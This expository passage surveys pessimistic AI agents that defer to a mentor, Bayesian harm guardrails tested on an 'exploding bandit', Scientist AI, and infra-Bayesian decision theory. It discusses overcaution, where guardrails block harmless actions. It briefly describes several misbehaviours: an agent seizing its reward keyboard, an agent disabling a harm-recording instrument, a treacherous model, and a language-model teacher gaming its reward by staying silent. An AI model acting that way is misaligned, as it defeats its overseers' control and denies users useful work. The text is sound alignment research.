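Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that plans for the worst case over complete world models, not only over reward models. A mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, can choose an action for the agent. The aim was to avoid kinds of failure that the designers have not thought of. They object that robust methods such as Iyengar's need roughly accurate transition probabilities for every state, which an agent could get only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

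The agent starts with a countable list of world models, gives each a positive prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The models can depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards, so the agent does not assume a Markov decision process. The environment never resets.

### How the agent decides

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale discounted totals to the same range. At each step, the agent does the following:

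1. It ranks the world models by posterior probability and keeps the smallest top group whose total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.
2. It computes each policy's value under every model in the group and takes the lowest. It then finds the policy for which this pessimistic value is highest, and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world model at random from its posterior. It also draws a mentor model, which is a guess at the mentor's policy, from a second posterior that it updates only when the mentor acts. X is the value that this mentor would get in this world.
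4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Without the mentor, the agent in the four-model example would run Fast for β below 0.99, Hedged for β from 0.99 up to 0.9999, and Idle for β of 0.9999 or more.

Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse where the usual watering schedule earns 0.6 per step. A new schedule earns 0.9 under a world model with 98 percent posterior probability, and 0.1 under a model with the other 2 percent. The discount factor is 0.99. The agent could try the new schedule for one step and go back if it fails. This plan is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.595 under the second, or 0.89 on average. Never trying the new schedule is worth 0.6 under both.

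With β at 0.95, only the first model counts and the agent adopts the new schedule. With β at 0.99, both count, and the agent rejects even the one-step trial because 0.595 is less than 0.6. If the first model is right, the agent gives up 0.3 per step to avoid a possible loss of 0.005. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both models predict the same harvests under the usual schedule, so the 2 percent never changes.

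Only the mentor can end this. Suppose the agent draws the first world model and a mentor model that uses the new schedule, so that X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15 percent chance of deferring. If the mentor then uses the new schedule, one harvest is enough to show which world model is correct. As long as the mentor doesn't use it, the agent expects it less and less and stays at 0.6.

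### Matching the mentor in the limit

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the world models, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring tends to zero.

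The proof starts from the fact that when the truth has a positive prior, every other model either comes to make the same predictions as the truth or loses all its posterior probability. After enough time, the top group contains only models whose predictions match the truth's. But they match only about what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does, so the models can disagree forever about the new watering schedule.

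The top models' predictions about the mentor's behaviour can't differ forever if that behaviour looks better than the agent's. In that case the agent would keep deferring with a probability above some positive level. Its own behaviour would then include the mentor's, and the top models' estimates of the mentor's value would converge to the true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, its policy must end up at least about as good as the mentor's.

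In the limit, the agent's gap to the oracle is no larger than the mentor's, so the mentor caps the loss as a safe fallback does. But the comparison starts both policies from the agent's current situation. If the agent ruined the greenhouse in its first week, it would only have to do as well as the mentor could in a ruined greenhouse.

There is also no bound on the loss after a given number of steps. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in such general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error along the agent's own path. Bounds on regret are impossible because of traps. For example, an agent that must pick one of two unmarked doors, one of which locks behind it forever, can't be sure of a small loss. Cohen and Hutter note that Kosoy (2019) did bound the regret of an agent with an expert mentor, but only for a finite set of Markov decision processes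 that includes the true environment.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. This is an easy case because the mentor keeps demonstrating both actions.

For complex environments, they offer only an informal argument, in an appendix. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what those people have observed, and hesitantly answer "very often". An agent with β at 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. However, a plan that depends on several uncertain patterns is less likely to work than any one of them is to hold. If a plan needs three independent patterns, each with a probability of 99.5 percent, the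 chance that all three hold is 98.5 percent. This is below β, so the top group must include a model in which at least one fails.

### Events that have never happened before

The third result concerns safety. Take any event E that a program can recognize from the history so far and the next action, within limits on computing time and memory that the designer sets in advance. The list of world models must include every model within those limits. Let μ_E be a world model that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and let w(μ_E) be its prior probability. Then

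P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The mentor may still cause E. If the mentor never would, E probably never happens.

The proof uses the fact that μ_E and the true model make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays fixed until then. The true model's posterior probability may fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. So if β is high enough, μ_E probably stays in the top group, and any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then takes another action, or defers if every action's pessimistic value is zero.

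Designers need only an upper limit on how hard the disaster, E, is to compute, not a definition of it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* by michaelcohen (2020), the forum post in which Cohen introduced the agent, gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The theorem covers only actions that make E happen immediately. "This action will probably lead to E next year" is also an event, but may be too hard to compute to fall within the limit.

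The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w(μ_E) is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit in a model's description, each extra bit needed to describe the world or the event halves the allowed gap between β and 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps and using the resulting posterior as the prior, which could give the true model a large weight. But the bits needed to describe E would still push the required β closer to 1.

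The proof holds whether E is good or bad, so the agent is just as unlikely to cause beneficial new events, such as the first cure for a disease, as harmful ones. Some new events are unavoidable. Reaching the thousandth step, for example, has never happened before, and every action at that step causes it. If the corresponding μ_E is in the top group, all actions have a pessimistic value of zero and the agent has to defer. Raising β brings more such models into the group, which is one reason a more pessimistic agent relies on its mentor for longer.

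### Bounding the number of queries

The total number of queries can be infinite even if the probability of deferring tends to zero. If that probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would query the mentor about 14 times in the first million steps, but the total would grow without limit.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a bound for an agent that ignores reward and only tries to imitate a demonstrator. The agent ranks the demonstrator's possible policies by posterior probability and keeps each policy whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked policies. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy gives that action, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose it keeps two policies, one that turns left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent,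 and another that splits evenly. The agent then turns left 50 percent of the time, turns right 30 percent and asks 20 percent.

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions and w the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy. Then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

If B is the right-hand side, the expected number of queries in T steps is at most B^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so the average rate of asking goes to zero. The true policy stays under consideration throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. With two actions, w at 1 percent and α at 0.1 percent, B is about 4.8 trillion, and the bound on queries is larger than the number of steps for any run shorter than that.

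Actual performance can be far better. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrator policies, Cohen and colleagues set α at 10⁻¹⁴. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times, and no client left because of bad recommendations. B is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this simulation if all the policies start with equal probability.

Some dependence on w is unavoidable, however. In the discussion of the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented the imitator, Paul Christiano described a case with N decisions and N hypotheses about the demonstrator, only one of which is right. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic, while the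 rest get it right. On every decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the agent can't tell whether that hypothesis is the true one, so it has to ask all N times. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, N is 1/w. Christiano thought the true policy's prior might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make the number of queries unacceptable. Cohen agreed that the number of queries could scale no better than 1/w in this case and that the proved bound was worse, but found the case unrealistic because early observations would rule out most wrong hypotheses in large batches.

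Vanessa Kosoy sketched a better scheme for predictable demonstrators. If dangerous hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε, and the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, the number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at one in 10,000 and δ at one in a million, that is on the order of 100 queries instead of a million. Christiano accepted this but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. They disagreed about how easily a model that predicts well until a chosen moment of treachery can be as simple as an honest one, and neither had a proof.

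### Recovering some of the reward

An imitator can't improve on its demonstrator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a reward-seeking agent whose KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator must stay within a fixed limit. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within the limit for the imitator is also within it for the demonstrator.

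An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives no such guarantee, because it assigns some probability to behaviours it can't rule out, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit. Cohen and colleagues tested this with the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher in 88.7 percent of comparisons.

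They could not test the pessimistic version because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. They expect it to be "decently superhuman" at best. The budget also has to be small, because with a budget of 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator could have about a 6 percent chance under the agent. The budget fully rules out only events that have zero chance under the demonstrator.

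In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) don't use Bayesian inference. They assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Even so, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking for help at a constant rate, although the mentor could avoid the catastrophe with certainty. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent's risk of catastrophe over the whole run, beyond the mentor's own, goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does its rate of asking. This result again compares the agent with the mentor, but only on safety, so it doesn't measure the reward lost to caution.

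### Objections and replies

All the Bayesian guarantees require the true world model to be on the agent's list of candidates. Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can contain every computable world model, which makes the assumption nearly harmless but the calculation impossible. Even with a short list, their planning algorithm evaluates every possible future up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If each step has two possible actions, two observations and three reward levels, there are more than 10⁴⁹⁵ futures.

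A practical substitute would probably lose the guarantee about new events, because that guarantee requires a μ_E for each event. A handful of neural networks trained on the same data might not include one that predicts disaster after an unprecedented action. Cohen's forum post suggests having an adversary search for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. For imitation, Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, but conjecture that a close approximation to the demonstrator would be enough.

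The mentor may also be unsafe. The theorem covers only unprecedented disasters, so it doesn't protect against a repeat of one the mentor has caused. Cohen and Hutter's approach requires less of a mentor than schemes in which a human watches for danger and intervenes, since a mentor might never stumble into a complicated disaster but also fail to recognize one in the agent's plans. Asking for help can also take too long, as when a self-driving car reaches a junction and can't wait for advice. An agent could predict that it will soon need help and alert the mentor early, though this would cause false alarms. Christiano raised a harder version of the problem, in which an unfamiliar crisis makes many systems stop and ask for help at once.

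The remaining objection is that the agent may be too cautious to act. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their agent is less extreme because it ignores models outside the top group, but Cohen writes in the forum post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for us to be confident that it is safe. Rohin Shah, commenting there, concluded that it might always defer. The theorem rules that out in the limit for any β below 1, but the agent could still defer for any finite length of time.

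A much lower β might prevent some disasters. In the appendix, Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent with two models of its rewards that both fit the data. In one, rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are. In the other, they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the agent believes the second model, it could gain by seizing the keyboard. If both models are in the top group, the pessimistic value of seizing it is low, because the operators would be dissatisfied. With the keyboard model at 96 percent and the other at 4 percent, a β of 0.97 is enough to include both. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation, not a settled result, and it fails if the operator-satisfaction model is too improbable to make the group.

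A designer who would accept human-level performance may not need pessimism. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. If they are right, ordinary imitation would avoid that danger without the extra queries, but it could earn no more reward than the people it imitates can.

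## A guardrail that bounds the probability of harm over plausible theories

A designer who wants better than human-level performance could let a capable agent propose actions and have a separate system block the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a *guardrail*. Before each action, it computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a limit C. The verifier has this role in the guaranteed safe AI framework.

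Bengio and colleagues call a world model a *theory*, and each theory gives its own probability that a proposed action will lead to harm. The designer needs some process that produces data about harm, but doesn't have to write down a definition of it. Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.

They compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk can badly underestimate a danger that only the right member sees, but always using the highest estimate can't underestimate it. Real theories are not equally plausible, however, and under the second rule even the least plausible one could block any action, so the guardrail needs a rule for which theories to consider.

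### Two bounds

The first rule applies when observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm the theory assigns to the action, then selects the theory with the highest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some number of observations N, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

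The proof relies on the fact that, with independent data, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. If w* and h* are its posterior and its probability of harm, and w and h are those of the chosen theory, then the choice guarantees that wh ≥ w*h*. Since w is at most w*, h can't be less than h*. However, the theorem doesn't specify N, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee has started to apply.

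The second rule works for any kind of data, including an agent's observations, which are rarely independent because its actions depend on what it has already seen. The rule ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all higher-ranked theories. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator selects policies in the same way. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any kept theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure never falls below the true probability of harm for any action at any step.

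The guarantee rests on a fact that Cohen and Hutter also used, that the true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. To see why, let w be the true theory's prior and wₜ its posterior after t observations, and follow the inverse, 1/wₜ. By Bayes' rule, an observation z multiplies the inverse by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is the average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected multiplier is

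Σ p(z) · m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

So the inverse doesn't grow on average. The chance that such a positive quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy at the start, sell when the price reached that level, and profit on average from a share that doesn't rise on average.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δw. If α is smaller than δw, that posterior always stays above α. The true theory then always passes the test, because the combined posterior in the test can't exceed 1. Since the set contains the true theory, the highest probability of harm in the set is at least the true probability.

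The argument requires the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin produces the data, but the only candidates are two equally biased coins, one favouring heads and the other tails. The posterior switches between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty about each. If only one of the two theories predicted a danger, the guardrail would sometimes fail to detect it.

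An invented example shows how differently the rules can treat the same action. Three theories start with equal priors, and the data have produced these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.0060 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.87 percent. The rule for independent data selects theory 3 and gives a bound of 60 percent. Under the rule for general data, the bound depends on how much confidence the designer wants. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. At 0.016, theory 3 is excluded and the bound is 2 percent. For 99 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so theory 3 is included and the bound rises to 60 percent.

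Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that avoids the ranking. It divides the highest product by δw, which here gives 36 percent at 95 percent confidence. With a small prior, it can easily exceed 100 percent and become useless. The bound is useful in other cases because it doesn't require the set of kept theories, which is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

### The exploding bandit

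The experiment tests the guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms has a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden reward vector determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible vectors is a theory, and all start with the same prior. The agent tends to pick arms with higher expected rewards.

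An episode lasts up to 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers wanted to imitate cases in which what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They set the threshold at the average reward to be expected from the best arm, which works out at about 4.1. The chance of an explosion therefore rises steeply with an arm's average reward:

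| Average reward of the arm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosion per pull | 0.1% | 1.7% | 13% | 45% | 81% |

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of the limit C. One guardrail uses the true reward vector, which a real guardrail would not know. Another uses the posterior average, a third uses the rule for independent data, and the fourth uses the rule for general data. An episode also ends if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

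The cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths when C was small enough, but at C = 0.1 deaths were common. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a 10 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent. The risk in this bandit should be lower, because the arms that pass a 10 percent limit have at most a 1.7 percent chance of exploding, but 25 pulls at 1.7 percent still carry a 35 percent risk. To keep the risk over an episode below 5 percent, C would have to be about 0.002.

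The posterior average also produced no deaths at small C. At larger values it led to frequent deaths and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The results for the general rule depended heavily on α:

- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at larger values of C.
- With middling α, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse.
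- With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce the reward too.

The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the general rule with a low α, although its assumptions don't hold here.

### Why the valid guarantee blocks so much

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Every theory starts with a posterior of 1/1,024, so all of them easily pass the test. Under one of them, every feature adds one to an arm's average reward, so the guardrail must treat each arm as if its average reward equalled its number of features, typically around five.

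The set-up is simple enough to work out what each guardrail does at the first step with C = 0.1:

| Guardrail | Share of arms allowed | Episodes with all ten arms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true vector | 53% | 3% |
| Posterior average | 38% | 1% |
| Worst theory, with a valid α | 5% | 57% |

More than half of the episodes would end before the first pull. The rule for independent data gives the same result at this step, because when all posteriors are equal, the theory with the highest probability of harm also has the highest product. If C is set to 0.2 percent to keep the whole-episode risk below 5 percent, the valid guardrail would block all ten arms in 90 percent of episodes.

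Settling for less confidence doesn't avoid the problem. The proof guarantees that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is above zero only if α is below 1/1,024. Any such α keeps all 1,024 theories at the start. So with a uniform prior over a list of any length, a guardrail with a nonzero guarantee begins by planning for the worst theory on the list.

Data should eventually shrink the set, but 25 steps leave little time. Suppose only the truth and one rival remain plausible, and their predictions of some arm's average reward differ by 1. Each pull of that arm then moves the natural logarithm of their posterior ratio by 0.5 on average. The rival leaves the set once the ratio reaches about 20,000 to 1, which takes about 20 pulls because the logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9. It can take fewer if many other theories fit the data as well as the truth does, because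 the test compares the rival with all of them combined. With 256 such theories, about nine pulls are enough.

Only pulls that distinguish the two theories provide useful evidence, and the guardrail decides which pulls the agent can make. Under a valid α and C = 0.1, the guardrail at first allows only arms with two features or fewer. Pulling such an arm reveals nothing about the other eight features, so the blocked arms that have those features tend to stay blocked. The greenhouse agent in the previous section was stuck for the same reason.

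The settings that worked tolerably in the experiment have no useful guarantee. Bengio and colleagues checked how often the general rule's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm, using an agent that chose arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions. At larger values of α, it was high enough far more often than the proof guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50 percent, a large α usually gave an underestimate. The rule did well overall because of less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

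The experiment also favours averaging, because the researchers draw the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the guardrails use as their prior. This makes the posterior average calibrated, so about 5 percent of the actions to which it assigns a 5 percent chance of harm will cause harm. The main reason to prefer the worst plausible theory is that the prior may be wrong, but the prior in this bandit is always correct. A test with a misleading prior would show whether the extra caution prevents deaths that averaging allows.

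### Can overcaution be bounded?

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and how much the resulting caution would hamper an agent. Overestimation is hard to avoid because some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is harmful.

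The same persistence can be useful. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when an instrument *records* harm. As long as the instrument works, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α both probably stay in the set. An agent might try to disable the instrument to do harm unrecorded. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail will block the first attempt. But, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the same caution can block harmless new actions.

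They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. In the bandit, a mentor who knew the safe arms could pull some that the guardrail blocks, and the rewards would be evidence against the theories on which those arms are dangerous. The mentor would have to cover every kind of action that the agent needs, though, and might take 20 pulls to settle a single difference of 1. Using the posterior after the demonstrations as a new prior, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, would also loosen the limit on α. If the true theory had a probability of 50 percent in the new prior, α could be as high as 0.025 at 95 percent confidence. A designer can't check that probability directly, so they would still have to judge how good the demonstrations were to choose α this way.

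Solving the other problems might raise the price of robustness. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors, and using similar methods to search for a cautious theory while the system runs. They would also like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. But a neural network makes errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find those whose risk the network underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the guardrail's estimates. A designer who adds a safety margin to allow for it will block more harmless actions.

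### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed building such guardrails from a *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing models as a guardrail.

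*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses an approximate posterior average over theories instead of the worst plausible theory. The guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 percent without the answer and the threshold is 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds. The system then withholds any answer that would raise the chance to about 0.2 percent or more.

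In the three-theory example, this guardrail would use a figure of 0.87 percent where the strictest rule used 60 percent. It would allow more harmless actions, but the designer would lose the bound on harm under the true theory. The safety argument depends on the posterior, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

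Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar scores on the training objective, and the other is the most that training can multiply that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect the first to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1 percent and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If the errors had a common cause, such as a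 failure to recognize one style of manipulation, the probability could be far higher.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of this work, states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" because the training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the errors that deception would require. This may be true of the predictor, but the guardrail built on it can still reduce performance a good deal. The cheating guardrail in the bandit had a perfect predictor, yet with C = 0.1 it would block every arm with an average reward of 3 or more.

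Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the predictor itself need not be less capable than a standard language model. They label each statement in the training data as either a fact or something somebody said. The labels add information without removing any, so in principle a good enough predictor could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions with the same architecture, data and computing power. They present this as an engineering requirement that nobody has yet verified.

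Several features of the design would reduce performance in use, including the margin for error. If the harm limit is 1 percent and the predictor's estimates may be off by 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail has to block everything with an estimate above 0.6 percent. The predictor can improve an estimate by averaging over several sets of possible explanations, but this takes more computation for each check.

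The limit on each answer has to be even stricter when a system is used for a long time, because many answers that are acceptable individually can add up to a serious risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. If a total risk of 1 percent is divided equally among 10,000 answers, each can add only one in a million. A system that can't estimate such small probabilities reliably would have to withhold most of its answers or accept a larger total risk.

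The guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being the cautious choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent would need a conservative default action. For example, if a patient asks whether to go to hospital, refusing to answer could do more harm than an imperfect reply.

The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't estimate how much the guardrail reduces performance. LawZero's research page describes an experiment on a different question, in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations.

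*Latent Coherence* (2026) bears more directly on whether a developer could use an existing model as the predictor. It tests whether frontier language models obey the law of total probability when inferring a hidden fact from evidence. Under this law, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities given each possible hidden fact, weighted by how likely each fact is. Scientist AI's training would penalize violations, but current models receive no such training, and earlier studies found that language models break even simpler rules of probability. A model might put the risk of an action at 0.5 percent when asked directly, while its answers about each possible cause combine to give 2 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would then allow the action if it used the first estimate and block it if it used the second.

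In a 2026 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio argued that Scientist AI need not cost more than current architectures and might be more capable. He also believes that developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that frontier models are advancing so fast, and are so expensive to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Attaching a guardrail to someone else's model would avoid that expense, but the developer would still lose the value of every harmless action the guardrail blocked.

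## Agents that use sets of probabilities in place of a single prior

The proofs for the guardrail and for Cohen and Hutter's agent both require the true world model to be among the candidates. Some theorists think no agent in the real world can meet this requirement. The main reason, given in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025), is that an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, and the world contains the agent itself, along with people and machines that may be more complex. A Bayesian agent with only computable hypotheses of modest size is therefore falsely certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

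Such a mistake can be harmless. In Gelb's example, an agent watches a coin and assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles at 50 percent, which is a reasonable approximation. The agent never stops making bad forecasts, however, if the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run.

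A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute it. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

Gelb also describes an opponent, Omega, who can exploit anyone with a single prior. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have yes or no as its answer. The player wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. Under any single distribution, one of the two answers is at least 50 percent likely, so betting looks worth at least 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the truth and the player's answers, and if the player would get either question wrong, Omega asks that one. The player gets both questions right only a quarter of the time, and so loses 47.5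 cents a round on average.

A player who plans for the worst over a set of distributions, including those in which Omega's choice depends on the truth, will refuse to bet. Refusing sacrifices 5 cents a round if Omega actually picks at random. (A player with a coin that Omega can't predict could do better still, by answering at random and gaining 5 cents a round.)

### Maxmin expected utility

The standard rule for choosing with a credal set is *maxmin expected utility*, which selects the option whose worst-case expected utility is highest. Robust MDPs apply it to transition probabilities.

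Economists were interested in the rule because people often behave as if they follow it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has the chosen colour. Most people value red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets on the second urn less than those on the first. No single prior can explain this, because under any prior the values of the two bets on an urn add up to $100. But if a person thinks the chance of drawing red from the second urn is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, each bet on that urn is worth $40 in the worst case.

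Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved exactly which preferences fit the rule. They start from five axioms:

- *Weak order.* The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive.
- *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity.* An option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
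- *Certainty-independence.* Mixing two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they follow the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions. If the person also prefers at least one option to another, the set of distributions is unique.

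The new axiom, certainty-independence, is weaker than its counterpart in ordinary expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with *any* third option preserves their ranking. The second urn shows the difference. Bets on red and black are each worth $40, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth $50, because it wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Mixing each bet equally with the black bet therefore raises the red bet's value to $50 but leaves the black bet's at $40. This violates the stronger axiom but not certainty-independence, which applies only to mixing with a sure payoff.

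The theorem gives a designer a rule for choosing with a given set of probabilities, but it doesn't specify which set to use. Nehring (2016) doubts that formal inference from a person's behaviour can establish anything beyond that behaviour. Someone who pays $40 for a bet on the second urn may think the chance of winning could be as low as 40 percent, or may think it is 50 percent and dislike vague odds.

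### Averaging some uncertainty and not the rest

*Infra-Bayesianism* combines sets of distributions with ordinary probabilities. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, set out the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They expect an agent to learn only some properties of the true environment, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0. A hypothesis is then the set of all environments that have a given property.

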